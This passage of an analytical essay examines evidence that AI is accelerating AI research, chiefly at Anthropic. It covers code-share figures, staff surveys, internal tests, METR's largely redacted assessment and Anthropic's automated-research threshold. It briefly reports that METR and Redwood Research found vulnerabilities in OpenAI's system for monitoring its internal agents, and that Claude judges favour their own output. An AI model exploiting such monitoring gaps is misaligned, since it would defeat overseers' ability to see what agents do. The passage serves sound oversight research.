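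Whether growth is "faster than exponential" also depends on the scale, because the logarithm of an exponential of an exponential is an ordinary exponential. A singularity depends less on the scale, because when a quantity goes to infinity, so does its logarithm. However, nobody can observe a quantity going to infinity.

Some scales can reach infinity without anything remarkable happening. An AI that succeeds at 99 percent of its tasks fails about once in 100, and at 99.9 percent it fails once in 1,000. If it reached 100 percent, the average number of tasks between failures would be infinite, even though the last improvement in its success rate was tiny. Ord compares this to the edge of a black hole, where an infinity in an early description turned out to come from the choice of coordinates. He has the same concern about METR's time horizon, which rates models by how long the tasks they can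 complete would take a person. A model with an infinite horizon would be perfectly reliable on tasks of that kind but might still be bad at learning new skills.

Burtsev measures capability by the cost of research tasks instead of trying to measure intelligence. He takes a fixed set of tasks, calculates how many times cheaper each has become at the same quality, and averages the natural logarithms of those ratios. If half of the tasks cost a tenth of what they did and the rest cost the same, capability has risen by 1.15. The result depends on which tasks he includes and how he weights them, and he describes it as a local measure that doesn't extend to intelligence in general.

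The logarithm also affects where the threshold lies, because steady progress on Burtsev's scale looks like acceleration when efficiency is measured directly. An auditor would have to fix both the tasks and the scale before the first round. Otherwise, a company could choose the ones that suited its announcement.

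## Measuring how far AI companies have automated their own research

AI companies have mostly measured their own automation, using tasks and scales they chose themselves. The main exception is an assessment that METR, which evaluates AI systems, carried out inside Anthropic in autumn 2026. Anthropic had published its own figures a few months earlier.

### Code written by Claude

In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code the company merged into its codebase. The share had been in the low single digits before February 2025, when Anthropic released a preview of its coding agent, Claude Code. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. That rate had been flat for four years before it began to climb in 2025, when Claude started to run code as well as suggest it. It climbed faster in 2026,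 when Claude could work alone for longer.

These figures are weaker evidence than they seem about who does the design work, the first of the five questions about a loop. If a researcher decides to test a new way of filtering training data and Claude writes the whole program, Claude's share of the code is 100 percent, even though the idea was the researcher's.

The eightfold figure is even harder to interpret. Anthropic calls it "almost certainly an overstatement" of the real gain in productivity, because it is based on the number of lines of code, not their quality. People also take on different jobs when code is easier to produce. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same. But Anthropic would hardly have had someone spend four years on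 that job, so the fixes did not save it four years of research.

Writing code is also only part of an engineer's work. If coding used to take 40 percent of the week and now takes an eighth as long, the engineer can do the same work in 65 percent of a week, which makes them about 1.5 times as productive, not eight times. Research may speed up by even less if engineers have to wait for chips to run the finished code.

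### Staff estimates and internal tests

In March 2026, Anthropic also polled 130 employees on its research teams about how much more they produced with Claude Mythos Preview than they would without AI. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic expected the true figure to be somewhat lower but found the general claim plausible.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains what a fourfold productivity gain would mean if taken literally. Anthropic would have to be indifferent between keeping its AI and giving it up in exchange for employees who did all their work, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast. The essay describes a gain of that size as very unlikely. An employee might honestly report a fourfold gain while thinking mainly of the tasks that AI does well.

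In a May review of Anthropic's previous risk report, METR (2026) had already found that the report's staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. METR's objections included the sample size, the framing of the questions, and the poor calibration it had previously found in people's answers to such questions. The last objection also applies to the March poll.

Three of Anthropic's tests don't rely on employees' self-assessments. In the first, an AI model tries to speed up the code that trains a small model. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make the code 4 times as fast. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. This is a large improvement in one skill, but code that can become 52 times as fast must have been very inefficient to begin with. Engineers have already tuned the code that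 trains a leading model, so there is much less left to gain.

The second test used an open problem in AI safety, which is how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one. The score runs from 0 percent, if the strong model does no better than its supervisor, to 100 percent, if it does as well as it would after training on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23 percent in a week. A team of Claude agents reached 97 percent, using a combined 800 hours of work and about $18,000 of compute. The agents designed every experiment, although people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rule. The agents' method did not transfer cleanly to full-size models.

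The third comes closest to measuring judgement. Anthropic found 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken a wrong turn, showed various models the work up to that point, and asked them for the next step. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model or the person had made the better suggestion. Claude Opus 4.5 won 51 percent of the comparisons, and Mythos Preview won 64 percent.

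Anthropic deliberately picked moments when the researchers had chosen badly, so neither percentage shows that the model has better judgement than the researchers. The rise of 13 points is more informative, since all the models faced the same moments. But the judge was also a Claude model, and Epoch AI found in its own tests that models prefer their own output to better work by people.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

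All of these tests measure parts of the research process, whereas METR tried to measure the result, how fast Anthropic's models are improving. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that Anthropic invited METR to examine its internal data and interview its staff while the company was preparing to go public. METR is funded by donations and took no payment for the work, though Anthropic provided free use of its models.

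Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and studied data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR saw test results for unreleased models, but Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR did not have unrestricted access to the models.

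The main public measure is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that the score rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

The estimate depends on which models go into it and how METR analyses them:

| Estimate | Pace, compared with the earlier one |
|---|---|
| Earlier Anthropic figure, without the newest internal models | About 1.7 times |
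| METR's main estimate | 1.9 times |
| With other developers' models included | 1.4 times |
| Range across METR's other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times |

METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or to 3. It suggests two explanations for the drop to 1.4. Anthropic's scores may have understated its earlier models, which would exaggerate the later acceleration. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do, which would not mean the acceleration was exaggerated.

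"Twice as fast" also depends on the scale. On Epoch AI's index, 15 points are worth about ten times the training compute. Going from 15 points a year to 30 therefore means that the yearly gain in effective compute, which combines training compute with algorithmic efficiency, rises from about tenfold to a hundredfold. The index covers mostly well-specified tasks with clear answers. In a study of an earlier acceleration, Epoch AI warned that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

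Much of the evidence behind the assessment is secret. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't already public, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" was redacted. Anthropic's stated reason was that the information could help other developers speed up. The redactions cover estimates of algorithmic progress, several intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion.

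Readers therefore have to take METR's overall judgement partly on trust. They have some reason to do so, since METR had criticised Anthropic's evidence in May and disclosed the redactions prominently. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) adds that the result surprised people at METR. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times that year. People who expected a different result are less likely to have read this one into ambiguous data.

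### Whether AI caused the speed-up

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. It tentatively guesses that AI accounts for most of the current speed-up, perhaps 80 percent. On the main estimate, Anthropic is progressing at 1.9 times its old rate. AI would account for 0.72 of the extra 0.9, so without it the rate would be about 1.2 times the old one. Even if METR is right on both counts, then, AI has made Anthropic's progress about 1.6 times as fast as it would otherwise be.

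METR thinks other factors contributed more to the acceleration when it began in late 2025. In response, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist (2024) proposed in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a page of short posts that dates from 2024) that the main factor was reinforcement learning. OpenAI's scores on the public Epoch index also began to rise about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when it began to train reasoning models with reinforcement learning. Nobody credited coding agents for that acceleration, because the agents of 2024 were too weak. Anthropic's scores showed no such change in 2024 but a very similar one in late 2025, perhaps because Anthropic was getting the same benefit from reinforcement learning a year later.

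In support of this, nostalgebraist points out that the two changes did not compound. If reasoning models and then coding agents had each doubled the pace, the best models should be improving four times as fast as before 2024. Instead, each company sped up once. Epoch AI dates the earlier change to April 2024 and estimates that the best score on its index rose 90 percent faster afterwards, an increase about as large as the one METR found at Anthropic.

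This explanation is compatible with METR's view of late 2025. The disagreement is about why progress was still fast a year later. METR attributes that mainly to AI, but its reasons are redacted. The faster pace could also have lasted without AI's help, since the acceleration of 2024 continued for two years. I don't think the public evidence rules out nostalgebraist's explanation. A second rise in Anthropic's pace would count against it, as would a new rise at OpenAI now that its engineers also have capable agents.

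### Anthropic's acceleration threshold

Anthropic had committed in advance to a definition of dramatic acceleration. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the precautions it will take as its models become more dangerous, contains a threshold for automated research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that Anthropic can meet this threshold in two ways.

One threshold is having a model that could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. This is close to the definition of the singularity as machines that design their successors, except that it only requires the model to be able to do the work. Anthropic wrote in November that Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, does not seem close to this threshold.

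The other is about pace. Anthropic must "observe or expect" two years' worth of progress in one year, measured against both the progress it would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest sustained progress it had seen without such help. Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration. A speed-up of 1.6 times from AI could therefore be enough if other factors supplied the rest.

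In its August risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast (Benzinga, *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs*, 2026). In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below a factor of two and added that exceeding two overall "seems plausible" (Brinsa, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, 2026). METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 times from one of the private indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

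METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner notes that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the models had not.

At the start of November, Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 6 November, the day after METR published its assessment, Cotra (2026) concluded in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic had already crossed it. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version. She judged that METR's two main findings, a doubled pace and a large contribution from AI, matched the policy's two main conditions.

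Four days later, Anthropic told investors that it met the threshold. It based this judgment on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. It therefore reached the same conclusion as Cotra on different grounds. Anthropic did not name the future models or say how much acceleration it expected from them or when.

Anthropic sensibly lets expectations count toward the threshold, because benchmark scores are available only after the research behind them is finished. A company that waits for them may act too late, and Anthropic has admitted that it noticed an earlier acceleration only afterwards. But a threshold that a company can meet by expecting something is no longer an operational definition. An auditor can check benchmark scores, but to check expectations, they would need Anthropic's forecasts, which the company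 redacted from METR's assessment.

### How much faster the researchers would have to be

Anthropic's policy points out that doubling the pace of progress is different from doubling researchers' productivity. Cotra estimates the difference in three steps.

First, models improve through both better algorithms and more training compute. If compute grows no faster than before, all of the extra progress has to come from algorithms. Suppose each had contributed 5 points a year to an index. To go from 10 points a year to 20 with compute still adding 5, algorithms have to add 15, three times as much as before. Cotra uses a range of two to three times to allow for uncertainty about the speed-up.

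Second, researchers need compute for experiments as well as time to think. Cotra assumes that labour and experimental compute matter equally, and uses a standard economic formula in which output rises with the square root of labour. Making algorithms improve two to three times as fast would then take four to nine times as much labour.

Third, faster research uses up the easier ideas sooner. Cotra guesses that after several months, keeping up the doubled pace requires speeding up labour about tenfold, as if researchers lived through ten days for every day outside. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelvefold, which she finds surprisingly close.

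I give that agreement little weight, because METR has shown that such reports are unreliable. The second step is also sensitive to the formula. Cotra's version implies an elasticity of substitution of one between labour and experimental compute, while Whitfill and Wu's two estimates were about 2.6 and about zero. Using their equation with equal weights, tripling research effort takes nine times as much labour if the elasticity is one, and about six times as much if it is 2. If it is 0.5, no increase in labour alone can triple research effort.

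If AI has caused most of a doubling at Anthropic, then either its labour can replace experiments to a useful degree or it has found ways to make experiments need less compute. Either would weaken the view that a shortage of chips must soon hold back an automated laboratory. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, though Anthropic redacted the details.

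Cotra concludes in her subtitle that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. The assessment doesn't show that the acceleration compounds, because it compares the average pace in one period with the average pace in the next. A pace that doubled once and then stayed constant could produce the same numbers. On an index that rises with the logarithm of compute, such a one-time doubling would mean that efficiency grows exponentially at a higher but constant rate.

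### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI disclosed that the share of its research compute going to coding agents rose a hundredfold from its level at the start of 2026. A share can't exceed 100 percent, so the agents must have started at 1 percent or less. The rise shows how quickly OpenAI changed the way it works, but compute is an input, and the agents could have used all the compute they were given without making research any faster.

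Two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, have also worked inside OpenAI, but on a different question. They spent three weeks testing the system that monitors the company's internal agents. Bot Mutiny reports that they found vulnerabilities in the version used up to 21 July. OpenAI says it has patched those that affected its working systems. Monitoring matters for the definition because a laboratory that lets agents do more of the design work needs a way to know what they are doing.

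OpenAI's public benchmark scores show the 2024 acceleration, but nostalgebraist sees no second one in them. Public scores may not reflect recent progress. At Anthropic, adding the newest internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. If OpenAI also has much stronger unreleased models, outsiders might not see a similar change.

Google DeepMind has disclosed less about its overall pace. AlphaEvolve cut Gemini's training time by 1 percent. Unlike a count of merged code, that figure measures a saving in something that limits research, but it covers only one change from more than a year ago.

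### What the measurements settle

Together, the measurements give fairly good answers to the first three of the five questions for Anthropic. People and AI do the design work together, and AI's share has grown quickly. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training a model, although researchers described "signs of life". AI therefore does not yet design its successors alone, and Anthropic has not reached recursive self-improvement as it defines the term.

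The work extends to the next model's training code, and each new Claude model takes over design work from the last, sometimes before the new model is released. Whether this counts as *self*-improvement depends on what an observer includes in the system, a difficulty Salvaggio raised. METR measured the progress of a company that consists of people, agents, chips and suppliers, and no single model improved itself.

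Nobody has answered the fourth question, whether the gain would last if compute and human labour were held fixed. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but compute was still growing. A self-improvement loop can speed up research at a company whose inputs grow every year and still fade once those inputs stop growing.

The fifth question, whether gains persist over many rounds, also remains open. METR's data after the change cover about a year. Several models came out in that time, but METR's public figures don't show how much each one contributed to improving the next.

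### The data that economists want companies to publish

Cunningham and colleagues ask AI companies for three kinds of data that the companies could share without revealing how their models work. Because these data are missing, the researchers base their own calibration on a staff survey and published estimates. In that calibration, a one-unit rise on the Epoch index has to raise research productivity by 15 percent, but it appears to raise it by about 9 percent.

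1. **The growth rate of algorithmic efficiency inside the laboratories.** Outside estimates disagree widely. A company could train to the same level of capability with last year's methods and this year's, and publish only the ratio of the compute used.
2. **The division of research spending** between people, data, compute for experiments, and compute for running AI models that do research. If a company ran ten times as many agents but its efficiency grew no faster, the extra agents would have added little.
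3. **Direct measures of what models contribute**, such as the share of technical advances that AI produced. This would be much more informative than a share of code, but someone would have to decide how to credit an advance that a person suggested and an agent made work.

Some of these data already exist. METR saw estimates of Anthropic's algorithmic progress but could not publish them. Mowshowitz supports a proposal by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress subpoena Anthropic. A subpoena could give legislators the unredacted assessment. A less confrontational option would be for several companies to give their figures to an outside evaluator, who could publish the average. This would protect each company's secrets better than publishing individual figures, but it could hide a company that was accelerating much faster than the rest.
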